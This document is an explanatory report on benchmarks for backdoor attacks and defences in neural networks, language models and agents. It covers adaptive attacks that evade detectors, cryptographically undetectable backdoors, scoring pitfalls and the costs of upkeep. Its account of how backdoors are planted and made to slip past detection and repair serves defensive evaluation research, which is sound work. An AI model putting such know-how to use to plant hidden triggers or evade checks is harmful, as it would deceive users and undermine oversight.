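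The team used the default settings from each defence's published code, and acknowledges that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. The failures on ImageNet therefore show only that these defences don't work there with their default settings. Researchers might close some of the gaps just by tuning them.

Even with no defence, AdvDoor and Narcissus succeeded less than 6% of the time on MNIST and less than 2% on ImageNet, so only CIFAR-100 offers a real test against all five attacks. The team also didn't adapt any attack to the defence being tested, although it criticises other researchers for the same omission.

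Abad and colleagues mainly recommend choosing tests for their variety rather than their number. Testing five attacks that all use visible patches reveals little more than testing one. They want every paper to include simple and difficult datasets, different families of network, old and recent attacks, and an adaptive attack. They also ask for run times, repeated runs, results on clean models and equal tuning for every method in a comparison. Finally, they propose a public list of baseline results that every new paper would report, so that researchers don't have to keep repeating the same experiments.

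### Turning a spreadsheet into a map

A spreadsheet of evaluations lists each test in its own row, with the defence, attack, dataset, network, poisoning rate and results. A coverage map groups those rows into cells and gives each cell a status. The example below uses three defences from Abad and colleagues' experiments.

The first step is to mark the impossible cells. The second is to remove tests in which the attack fails even without a defence, such as AdvDoor's on ImageNet.

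To map the gaps, suppose a defence works if it cuts the attack success rate to 5% or less and lowers clean accuracy by no more than 20 points from that of a network with no attack and no defence. On CIFAR-100, NAD and PDB cut the success rate of simple triggers to 1% or less and left accuracy at 60% to 70%, so both pass.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, simple triggers | ImageNet, 1% poisoned, false labels | ImageNet, 1% poisoned, correct labels | Attack designed around the defence |
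|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | Worked | Failed | Impossible | Not tested |
| PDB | Worked | Did not finish | Impossible | Not tested |
| Metasift | Failed | Worked | Impossible | Not tested |

The map shows that PDB has succeeded only in easy conditions and that its harder test ran out of time. "Did not finish" is a failure for a user with a ten-hour limit, but it remains an open question for a funder with more computing to offer. The map should therefore keep "did not finish" separate from both "failed" and "not tested".

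If the limit on lost accuracy were five points instead of 20, NAD and PDB would fail in the first column as well. A public map should therefore let readers change the limits and see the numbers behind each status.

The last column is blank because it covers only this set of experiments. The paper that introduced a defence may report a test against an adaptive attack, and the spreadsheet of 183 papers would show whether it does. The column could include that result, labelled as coming from the defence's own paper.

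### Choosing which blank to fill

Most blanks aren't worth filling. One simple way to rank them is:

priority = chance of the attack in a year × harm if it succeeds ÷ cost of the test

Imagine a company that trains a photo classifier on pictures from the web. All the numbers below are invented.

| Test | Chance | Harm | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB on ImageNet, with a longer time limit | 2% | $500,000 | $1,000 | 10 |
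| Metasift on ImageNet, against an attack designed around it | 1% | $2,000,000 | $10,000 | 2 |
| NAD on CIFAR-100, against an attack designed around it | 1% | $20,000 | $5,000 | 0.04 |

The third test comes last because few real products use images as small as CIFAR-100's. The order of the other two depends on a guessed probability. If the company put the chance of an attack designed around Metasift at 6%, that test would score 12 and move to the top. A funder should try a range of guesses and start with the tests that rank high under most of them.

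The formula doesn't account for whether a result would change anyone's decision. For example, NAD has already failed against ordinary attacks on ImageNet, so testing it there against a cleverer attack would be pointless. Such cells are worth removing before ranking the rest.

Costs are easier to estimate than chances, but averages can mislead here too. Abad and colleagues' completed runs averaged about an hour and a half, but several ImageNet runs hit time limits of 10 or even 24 hours. Someone also has to design an adaptive attack, and that work may cost far more than the computing.

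### A separate table for every kind of model

Researchers have built separate benchmarks for different kinds of model, so a single overview of the whole field would be hard to produce. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers federated learning, in which many phones or organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant sends changes to the model's weights to a central server, which combines them, and an attacker may control some of the participants. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers diffusion models, which create pictures by gradually removing noise. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) covers vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents, which plan, store memories and use tools.

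| Benchmark | Tasks | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackFed | Classifying pictures, judging sentiment, predicting the next word | 14 | 17 |
| BackdoorDM | Creating pictures from noise or text | 9 | 4 |
| BackdoorVLM | Captioning pictures and answering questions about them | 12 | None |
| BackdoorAgent | Answering questions, coding, using websites, driving | 7 | None, apart from one preliminary check |

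Nearly half of the 36 attack-defence pairs in BackdoorDM can't be tested because the attack and the defence apply to different types of model. Two of the four defences work on models that create pictures from noise alone, and the other two work on models that follow a text prompt. Most of the attacks also apply to only one of these types.

BackdoorVLM has no defence results and lists this as a limitation. Running defences against the current attacks would not be enough to fill this gap, because several of the attacks are too weak at the main poisoning rate of about 1%. A small patch on the picture, meant to make the model LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer, worked 0% of the time at that rate and 99% of the time at 5%. Attacks with a text trigger worked almost every time at 1% for most of the attackers' goals. When an attack combined a text trigger with a picture trigger, the text alone was usually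 enough to set it off. A defence that inspects only pictures would therefore miss many of these attacks.

BackdoorAgent's defence check suggests that a defence's results in one table may not apply to another. CleanGen, BackdoorLLM's best defence against jailbreaks, relies on backdoored models giving unusually high probability to the words the attacker wants. Feng and colleagues looked for that signal in agents and found only a small, inconsistent difference, even though the backdoors were working. They suggest this is because an agent mixes the harmful step with many ordinary ones. They checked only the signal, so the result doesn't show that CleanGen itself fails on agents.

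BackFed has the fullest set of defences, and they fail most clearly against IBA, an attack that optimises its trigger during training. On CIFAR-10, IBA succeeded 100% of the time against all six detectors and six of the seven methods that change how the server combines updates. However, Dao and colleagues also found that optimised triggers could fool the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning had begun, so a defence might remove the backdoor completely and still look like a failure in this table.

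A summary can also omit a defence's success. Dao and colleagues write that IBA and a similar attack, A3FL, defeated all the detectors. But in their table, a detector called BackdoorIndicator cut A3FL's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 17%, from 97% with no defence. However, only 13% of the updates it flagged were malicious. A researcher looking for a starting point would still want to know about this result.

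Attacks can also be tested under easy conditions. The distributed attack DBA splits a trigger into pieces and gives one to each malicious participant. Its inventors assumed that these participants would all take part in the same rounds of training. When Dao and colleagues chose participants at random, DBA succeeded 38% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 58% for an ordinary trigger of the same size.

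Even within one benchmark, the choice of measure can change the result. BackdoorDM includes an attack called EvilEdit that makes a model draw a cat when the prompt asks for a dog. Its success rate was 37% when measured with an image classifier and 61% when measured with GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues prefer GPT-4o because it can also check whether the rest of the picture matches the prompt. Another attack, also measured with GPT-4o, replaced the dog 97% of the time but kept only 6% of the other details.

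These four are far from a complete list. Lin and colleagues name older benchmarks for text classifiers and for a mix of pictures, text and audio, while Dao and colleagues name FLPoison as their closest rival. *AGENTQ* (2026), a paper on backdoors in agents, lists four more benchmarks for agent safety in general. A funder who wants to know whether a defence works across several kinds of model has to combine results from tables that use different attacks and measures.

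### Do researchers follow the tables?

The best evidence that a benchmark can steer research comes from contests such as TrojAI, where teams adjusted their predicted probabilities to suit the scoring rule. But those teams had chosen to compete, and many had IARPA funding, so their behaviour doesn't show that other researchers will fill gaps they see in a public table.

IARPA wanted public datasets and a leaderboard partly to reach those other researchers as well. Reese and colleagues write that they "had hoped to engage with the research community more than was achieved", but add that researchers around the world did use the datasets.

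Two defences from 2026 illustrate this sort of influence. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore it. This also weakens the attacker's backdoor, apparently because backdoors with the same goal change the model's internal activity in similar ways. The researchers built their experiments on BackdoorLLM's code, used its scoring method, and concentrated on jailbreaks, where BackdoorLLM's defences had done worst.

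Iwahana and colleagues say their motive was that existing defences often failed in their own experiments, although their work looks like a response to a gap in the tables. Their triggers were an odd string of letters, a writing style and a sentence structure. Only the first kind appears in BackdoorLLM's defence table, so their results fill little of it. Their method also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's goal.

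*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents the second defence, which protects users of LoRA adapters, small add-on files that adapt a language model to a particular task. Its jailbreak tests are closer to the grid because they use the same five attacks as BackdoorLLM's defence table. The method cut the average attack success rate from 77% to 39% on one model, from 74% to 40% on another and from 78% to 50% on a third. Fine-tuning, pruning and CROW left the rate between 72% and 80%, so BackdoorLLM's finding that these defences don't stop jailbreaks also holds for newer models.

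Huo and colleagues argue that existing defences don't suit people who trust the main model, want to leave it unchanged and doubt only the adapter. Again, the stated motive isn't a gap in a table. Yige Li, who led BackdoorLLM, is a co-author, so this is partly a team reusing its own benchmark. The comparison leaves out CleanGen, and the experiments use different models from BackdoorLLM's defence table, so readers can't tell whether CleanGen or the new method is better.

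BackFed offers a more direct test, because Dao and colleagues explicitly ask for new defences against optimised attacks such as IBA and A3FL. If tables direct research, defences that cite this request should appear. *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (2026), a review of distributed attacks like DBA, already cites BackFed. This is a small sign of interest in another of BackFed's findings, but it doesn't show that BackFed prompted the review.

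A popular benchmark may also narrow research to whatever it measures. Ready-made attacks are easy to run and reviewers expect familiar comparisons, so researchers have a reason to repeat the choices of earlier papers. In Abad and colleagues' census, which fits this account, papers keep using the same old attacks, small images and ResNets, and the newest of the five defences most often used for comparison dates from 2021. The team worries that defences have become fitted to these conditions, and its ImageNet results give that worry some support.

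But shared benchmarks can't have started the habit, because BadNets and CIFAR-10 were standard choices before BackdoorBench appeared in 2022, although BackdoorBench may have helped to keep them popular. The convenience of shared benchmarks can also widen research, depending on which attacks the organisers make easy to run. Huo and colleagues tested five attacks, including two whose triggers combine several parts or take several forms, and a team starting from nothing might have stopped at one or two.

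There is little causal evidence in either direction. Abad and colleagues' spreadsheet could help, because it records each paper's year and the attacks used. A researcher could check whether an attack became more popular after BackdoorBench added it, compared with similar attacks that BackdoorBench left out. The comparison would be imperfect, since organisers tend to add attacks that are already becoming popular. A funder could run a cleaner test by listing 40 important blank cells, advertising 20 chosen at random, and counting how many in each group researchers had filled two years later.

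## When does a good score fail to mean protection?

A low attack success rate in a table can mislead a buyer, who will probably take it as a sign of protection. This can happen even if every number is correct, because a real attacker behaves differently from a test, and a score from a few models is weak evidence of how a defence will perform on a thousand others.

### Attackers can read the table

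A public table measures defences against already published attacks. A real attacker can look up the defence, work out what it relies on and design an attack that avoids it. In an adaptive evaluation, the evaluator does the same and keeps trying for as long as a determined attacker would. More than half of the papers in Abad and colleagues' census considered an adaptive attack, but BackdoorBench runs the same attacks against every defence.

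Researchers met this problem earlier with adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that cause errors in a network with no backdoor. DEEPSEC, a platform from 2019, tested many attacks against many defences. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, pointed out that its developers had built the attacks against an undefended network and then replayed them on the defended ones. The developers concluded that all the defences were more or less effective, but most of them gave no protection against the best attacks known at the time.

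*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a leaderboard that combines fixed and adaptive tests. It tests every entry with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). The settings never change, but the attacks run directly on the defended network, and an image counts against the network if any attack succeeds. Three attacks use the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the answer, and the fourth uses only the network's outputs.

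The fourth attack has less information than the others, so it should rarely beat them. If adding it lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points, AutoAttack prints a warning that the defence may only be obstructing the gradients. One network with this problem had a robust accuracy of 52.4% in its own paper and 18.5% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues gave the fourth attack 30 random starting points instead of one. The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved, and outsiders can submit stronger attacks.

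RobustBench achieves this reliability by covering fewer defences. It excludes those that give an attacker no useful gradients, involve randomness or run an optimisation for every input, because AutoAttack can't test them dependably.

The original AutoAttack leaderboard is no longer maintained, according to RobustBench, which replaced it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 models in four RobustBench tracks in July 2026. In the largest track, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen from 66.6% in 2021 to 75.3%. The newest CIFAR-10 models in the count date from 2024, so progress there may have slowed. Bunzel also compared the models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, which the leaderboard doesn't do, and found that the models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on ordinary images, depending on the track.

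Backdoor tables could copy the column for the strongest known attack, but filling it in would take more computation. AutoAttack runs on a trained network, whereas a backdoor attacker usually acts before or during training, so each new attempt requires training the network and running the defence again. The column should also record how much effort went into the attack, because surviving one afternoon of attempts is only weak evidence that a defence works.

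### Hard to find or hard to remove

Most tables score detectors and repairs separately, but an attacker facing a careful defender has to get past both with the same model. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) studied this as two games. In the first, the defender trains on data that includes the attacker's pictures, repairs the model with a small set of trusted pictures, and is scored on clean accuracy and how often the attack still succeeds. In the second, the defender receives either a poisoned or a clean model, chosen by a coin flip, and has to say which it is.

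The attacker's main choice is how many pictures to poison. Poisoning too few leaves the backdoor weak and easy to remove, while poisoning too many makes it easier to detect. The table shows results for BadNets with the team's own detector.

| Dataset | Poisoned pictures | Attack success rate | Detector's ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
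| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

An invented example shows why separate scores mislead. Suppose that a detector misses attack X 90% of the time, but a repair cuts its success rate to 5%. The detector misses attack Y only 10% of the time, but Y still succeeds 80% of the time after the repair. If the repair works equally well on the models that the detector misses, a defender who uses both methods faces these risks:

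attack X: 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%  
attack Y: 0.10 × 0.80 = 8%

Multiplying the worst scores from each column would give 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%, a risk that neither attack poses. A joint score can also reveal the opposite problem, an attack that is only fairly good at each task but good enough at both.

The trade-off was weaker on CIFAR-10 once the backdoor's success rate was close to 100%. Beyond that point, extra poisoned pictures still made the backdoor harder to remove but only slightly easier to detect, so an attacker could add more of them with little extra risk of detection.

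Lukas and Kerschbaum write in their abstract that their defences "mitigate all tested attacks" with a loss of at most two points of accuracy. This is true of the six published attacks they tested, but not of two attacks they designed with knowledge of their own defences. The one that only poisoned data still worked at least 35% of the time after the repair, though it was easy to detect. The other, which requires the attacker to control training, worked at least 75% of the time and kept the detector's ROC-AUC at or below 0.66. A table with only the published attacks would not show either failure.

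### Settings chosen with the answers in hand

When researchers report whichever setting leaves the lowest attack success rate, as BackdoorLLM did for random word choice, they use information that a real defender doesn't have, because measuring that rate requires the trigger.

Lukas and Kerschbaum used a good alternative. The defender plants a practice backdoor in a model, tries many settings on it, and keeps those that remove most of the backdoor without lowering accuracy by more than two points. The defender then uses the same settings against every attack. The researchers repeated the search for each dataset, network and amount of trusted data, which is fair because a defender knows all three.

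The defences still had two advantages. First, the practice attack, BadNets, was also one of the six test attacks, so a stricter test would leave it out. Second, a defence's effectiveness was defined as the lowest attack success rate within the limit on lost accuracy. A real defender can measure accuracy as it falls but can't tell when the attack is weakest, so the rule for when to stop a repair should be fixed in advance too.

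When all the defences were tuned equally, a simple method beat more elaborate ones. The researchers gave each defence trusted images equal to 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Fine-tuning with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, cut the success rates of the six attacks to between 4% and 13%. NAD left them between 23% and 95%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is a reason to doubt comparisons in which researchers tuned only their own method.

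### Scores that rise with every attempt

A secret test set gradually leaks information through the scores. Suppose a contest has 500 models, half of them backdoored, and entrants submit lists of answers and see their accuracy. An entrant could submit 100 lists of random guesses, keep the lists that score above 50%, and take a majority vote among them for each model. By a rough calculation, the vote would be right about 60% of the time on those 500 models and 50% of the time on any others. Honest entrants do a milder version of this whenever they keep a change because it raised their score.

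Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analysed this trick and proposed a leaderboard that resists it. The Ladder works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point of error, and keeps a record of the entrant's best published error rate.
2. When a new submission arrives, the organiser calculates its error rate on the secret data.
3. If the new error rate beats the record by more than one step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest step, and it becomes the new record.
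4. Otherwise, the organiser publishes the old record again.

Suppose the record error rate is 20%. A submission with a rate of 19.5% gets back 20%, and one with 18.3% gets back 18%. The first entrant can't tell whether the change helped slightly, did nothing or did harm, so small lucky gains can't add up.

With k submissions and n test items, the possible error in the published best score grows roughly as follows:

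ordinary leaderboard: √(k ÷ n)  
Ladder: at most ∛(log k ÷ n)

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first by 10 and the second by only about 1.26.

Choosing the step size in advance is hard, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates it. It compares the new submission with the best one item by item, takes the standard deviation of the differences, and divides by √n. They tested this version on 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a machine-learning contest on the website Kaggle. The rankings barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. The original leaderboard had drifted little, so this test shows only that the Ladder does no harm to an ordinary contest. The evidence that it helps comes from a simulated attack with 4,000 secret labels, in which the ordinary leaderboard quickly became misleading while the Ladder's scores stayed close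 to the true ones.

An entrant with several accounts can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An organiser who lets favoured entrants test in private creates a similar problem.

Backdoor contests would need some changes to use the Ladder, because Blum and Hardt's proof covers scores that average a limited error over separate test items, while ROC-AUC compares pairs of models. The Ladder also can't protect BackdoorBench, because BackdoorBench's models are public. TrojAI instead used a second secret set, which can reveal drift after it has happened.

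### Twelve out of twelve

A detector that catches 12 out of 12 backdoored models has a measured detection rate of 100%, but its true rate could be much lower. If the true rate is p and the models are independent, the chance of catching all 12 is p¹². A standard 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% of the probability beyond each end, so its lower limit is the value of p for which a perfect result would happen 2.5% of the time:

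p¹² = 0.025  
p = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74

The result could therefore come from a detector that misses about one backdoor in four. Detecting six out of six backdoors gives a lower limit of 54% on the detection rate, and detecting 100 out of 100 gives 96%. BAIT's perfect score in TrojAI's April 2024 round was based on fewer than 12 backdoored models, since some of the 12 test models were clean.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. Microsoft's scanner raised none on 13 clean models, so the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/13), or about 25%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a team would have to test about 370 clean models without a false alarm. To show that it is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,700.

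Testing more pictures can't make up for testing too few models. A score in BackdoorBench may be based on thousands of triggered pictures, but if they all went through one trained network, the score is precise only for that network. Another training run could produce a different score. Lukas and Kerschbaum had just three ImageNet models for each setting in their detection tests because training takes so much computation.

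Random variation can be large enough to change a ranking. When Carlini ran one DEEPSEC attack 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If two attacks vary that much and each is run once, the gap between them must exceed 1.96 × √2 × 6.8, or about 19 points, to be statistically significant. DEEPSEC gave no error bars. A backdoor table should give each result an interval that reflects variation across repeated training runs, and should treat defences with no clear difference as tied.

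### When backdoors are rare

Backdoors are probably far rarer in a public repository than in TrojAI's rounds. Suppose a company scans 100,000 models and one in 1,000 is backdoored. A detector with a 95% detection rate flags 95 of the 100 backdoored models. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags a clean model.

| False alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
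|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

In a contest where half of the models are backdoored, the detector in the first row would be right about 95% of the models it flagged, but in the repository the same detector would be right about only 2%.

The detector could still be useful. Only five of the 94,910 models it doesn't flag have backdoors, or about one in 19,000, so the company could focus on the 5,090 it does flag. If a second test had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, about 90 backdoored models and 250 clean ones would fail both, and the share with a backdoor would rise to 27%. The mistakes may not be independent, though, because a natural backdoor in a clean model could set off both tests.

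ROC-AUC can hide this problem because it covers every threshold, including many that would produce far too many false alarms. For scanning a repository, a more useful score is the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate of 0.1% or 1%, reported with the number of clean models tested. Readers can then apply their own estimate of how common backdoors are.

### The average attack and the best attack

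The table below uses invented figures to show the attack success rate, in per cent, that remains after each of two defences. In this example, both defences leave clean accuracy the same.

| Defence | Patch | Blend | Warp | Edit | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 70 | 19 | 70 |
| B | 22 | 25 | 20 | 29 | 24 | 29 |

Defence A has a better mean score than B but does worse against its strongest attack. An attacker who knows that the target uses A will choose Edit and succeed 70% of the time. No attack in the table succeeds more than 29% of the time against B.

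DEEPSEC ranked defences by their average score and highlighted NAT as the best on CIFAR-10. According to Carlini, stronger attacks had already shown that NAT was weaker than a rival method that DEEPSEC also tested. The averages also combined results for attackers with different limits on how they could change a picture, which treats an attacker as choosing among them at random. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues more generally that a model designed to minimise average risk may do very badly in the worst case, which matters most where one failure could be catastrophic.

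The mean is more useful if most attackers don't know or care which defence they face. Suppose some attackers choose the best attack in the table and the rest pick Patch, Blend or Warp at random. Defence A is then better if fewer than about a third choose the best attack, and B is better otherwise. A buyer who can estimate that share can use it to choose between the defences instead of relying on either column alone.

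In a worst-case ranking, a single bad training run can decide a defence's position. Each additional attack can only worsen a defence's result, so a thoroughly tested defence may rank below one that faced three easy attacks. A fair ranking therefore needs repeated runs and the same attacks for every defence.

### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

Better testing can't catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some backdoors, no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. They gave two main ways to build such backdoors, which work against different kinds of defender.

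The first construction works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoor activates only on inputs that carry a valid signature in their fine details. The proof assumes, as most cryptographers do, that some functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse (one-way functions). Under that assumption, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Trigger inversion would therefore fail, and so would any test that only feeds the model inputs. A defender who reads the weights might still notice the part of the model that checks signatures, which this construction doesn't hide.

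The second construction is undetectable even to a defender with all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights that training never changes. Anyone who sees one triggered input next to its original can work out the key.

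These theorems rule out a detector that works on every model, if the cryptographic assumptions hold. They don't show that ordinary backdoors such as BadNets are undetectable. The class of affected networks may also be growing. In the MIT lecture *Backdoors in ML*, Vafa (2026) described a newer construction for some deep networks in which the honest and backdoored weights are statistically almost identical, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help a detector. Among other conditions, the network must have a random first layer that compresses the input. An attacker with the key can take any input and find a very different one that gets the same answer.

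An attacker who can only poison data has fewer options. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

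The result doesn't give defenders a way to obtain examples of the trigger, which is often the hardest part. It also doesn't cover attacks that optimise the poisoned inputs or tamper with the weights or the random numbers. The 2022 theorems rely on those two kinds of tampering, so they are consistent with the result.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

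One method, already suggested in the 2022 paper, is to add random noise to an input several times and average the model's answers. This works if the trigger is a small change and the noise is larger. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger, or corrupt the model's answers for every input near the target. More noise also makes the model less accurate.

The 2024 method queries the model on random inputs instead of nearby ones. In his lecture, Vafa explained it with a calculator that has occasional bugs. To find 595 + 1,431 without trusting the calculator on that sum, the user chooses a random number r, calculates (595 + r) + (1,431 − r), repeats this many times and takes the most common answer. Whoever planted the bugs can't predict which sums the user will enter, and a calculator that is usually right will be right on most of them.

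This method works only if the correct answers follow a pattern that links one input to others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for tasks in which the answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple functions of yes-or-no inputs. The defender has to assume that the task has such a pattern. The model must also be accurate on average, but the defender can check that with a modest number of test examples. The defender doesn't need to assume anything about the attacker's trigger.

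In the basic method for linear functions, guaranteeing accuracy on every input can increase the error by a factor of 20 times the number of input features. With 1,000 features, the original model would have to be accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs to guarantee an answer within 1 on every input. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models. Recognising a traffic sign isn't known to follow any pattern as simple as a linear function.

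## What does it take to keep a table correct and running?

A table needs upkeep even if it starts out accurate. Researchers publish new attacks and defences, software updates break old code, and users find mistakes in results that other papers have already cited. Somebody has to add the new methods, repair the code and correct the results for as long as people rely on the table, often long after the paper that introduced it came out.

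### Correcting old results

A single scoring fault can misrank many models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested publicly available language models. One of its tests had 1,324 hard maths problems, and the scoring program looked for each answer in a closing sentence with fixed wording. If a model put a correct answer in a box instead, the program often marked it wrong. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that Hugging Face replaced the program and re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024. On average, models gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores, and some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

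Users had also helped to find an earlier bug, which affected about 150 models. The leaderboard's team reported this in *About GSM8K Scores* after Weyaxi asked why some results were changing.

Backdoor tables contain errors as well, such as the baseline in BackdoorLLM's defence table that seems to have been copied from the wrong column. An organiser who fixes a number like that should keep the old one available, with the date of the change, so that readers can make sense of papers that cited it. Epoch AI, a research group, did this for FrontierMath, its collection of difficult maths problems. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that on 12 June 2026 the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12, and it links to the old version.

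Organisers can avoid many reruns by saving every answer a model gives, as well as its score. One model's answers for 10,000 test pictures, each with and without the trigger, take up about 20 kilobytes, so all 15,360 cells in BackdoorBench's main grid would need about 300 megabytes. If somebody then found a mistake in the scoring code, the organisers could recalculate the whole table without rerunning any models.

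Some tests also stop being useful. Hugging Face replaced the tests on its leaderboard in June 2024 because models had become too good at the old ones, according to Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*. A backdoor table should be slower to drop easy tests. Most defences in BackdoorBench stop the BadNets attack, so their scores on it barely distinguish them, but a new defence might still fail there and a buyer would want to know. The organisers could keep BadNets as an entry check and leave it out of the averages.

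### The cost of one more row

BackdoorBench's main grid has 12 attacks, 16 defences, 5 poisoning rates, 4 networks and 4 datasets. A new defence can start from the saved backdoored models, but a new attack needs its own models before anyone can test the 16 defences on them:

new defence: 12 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 960 runs  
new attack: 5 × 4 × 4 × (1 + 16) = 1,360 runs

The totals in the table are estimates based on 1.5 hours per run on one graphics processor (GPU), about the average in the re-test by Abad and colleagues, and a price of $2 per GPU-hour. They are upper limits because some combinations are impossible.

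| Change | Runs | Days on one GPU | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New defence | 960 | 60 | $2,880 |
| New attack | 1,360 | 85 | $4,080 |
| New poisoning rate | 3,264 | 204 | $9,792 |
| New dataset or network | 4,080 | 255 | $12,240 |
| Whole grid from scratch | 16,320 | 1,020 | $48,960 |

Fixing a bug in the code for an existing method can take as much computation as adding a new method, because the organisers have to run that method's experiments again.

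Costs multiply because each new item has to be combined with every item on the other dimensions. Doubling the number of attacks, defences, rates, networks and datasets would multiply the number of defence runs by 2⁵, or 32. Running everything five times to measure random variation would raise the cost of the current grid to about $245,000. Each addition also increases the number of runs needed for the next one. With all 32 defences from the journal version in the grid, a new attack would need 2,640 runs instead of 1,360.

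The assumption of 1.5 hours is too low for large datasets. If each run on a new dataset took ten hours, adding the dataset would cost $81,600, more than the whole existing grid.

Language models add a storage problem. Reese and colleagues report that the 24 models in TrojAI's April 2024 round took up 305 gigabytes, or nearly 13 gigabytes each. One row of 80 backdoored models of that size would take up about a terabyte. Saving every repaired model from 16 defences would add 16 terabytes.

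### Cheaper ways to fill a grid

For each new defence, the organisers could run a random tenth of the cells. That would take 96 runs, or six days on one GPU. Suppose the attack success rate after the defence varies between cells with a standard deviation of 35 points. The sample average would then usually be within seven points of the average for the full column:

1.96 × 35 ÷ √96 ≈ 7

However, a sample can easily miss a defence's failures. If the defence fails in only ten of the 960 cells, the sample has about a 35% chance of missing all ten.

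Another option is to test the extremes first. For all 12 attacks, the organisers could use the lowest and highest poisoning rates, two very different networks, and one easy and one hard dataset. This also takes 96 runs, and they can stop early if the defence fails badly. But results don't always fall between the extremes. Anti-Backdoor Learning missed LC's poisoned pictures at a 5% rate but caught them at 10%, so testing only at 0.1% and 10% could have hidden that failure. Adding a middle rate would raise the total to 144 runs, which seems worthwhile.

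The cheapest option for organisers is to let researchers run their own methods and then check some of the results themselves. Hugging Face moved in this direction in February 2026, when it began letting users submit results from their own evaluations for display on its site, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

Suppose that a defence's inventors submit all 960 results with their code, and the organisers then choose 20 at random to rerun. If 10% of the results are wrong, the chance of catching at least one is:

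1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 18%. The check takes 30 hours of computing instead of 1,440.

Reruns can't catch unfair tuning, though, because the numbers would still reproduce if the inventors had chosen the best settings for each cell after seeing the answers. The organisers therefore need a rule for choosing settings, and should run the spot checks with settings fixed in advance. They should probably also check the best results more often, because those influence readers most.

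A contest with a closing date avoids most upkeep. The organisers of the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a contest on weakening backdoors, announced its final results on 18 February 2026. They ranked teams by the geometric mean of usefulness and backdoor mitigation, so a defence that stopped every attack but ruined the model would still score poorly. The winning team scored 91.0 overall but 76.2 on its worst task. These results can stay unchanged as a record of the contest, but they will become less useful to defenders as new attacks appear.

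### Work for AI agents

AI agents already help with some kinds of upkeep. *How I automate my own job at Hugging Face using agents* (Rogge, 2026) describes agents that find papers whose models or data are on scattered hosting services, then ask the researchers to move them to Hugging Face. Most replies were positive, and one researcher proposed uploading a 400-gigabyte dataset. Similar agents could help save files before their links break.

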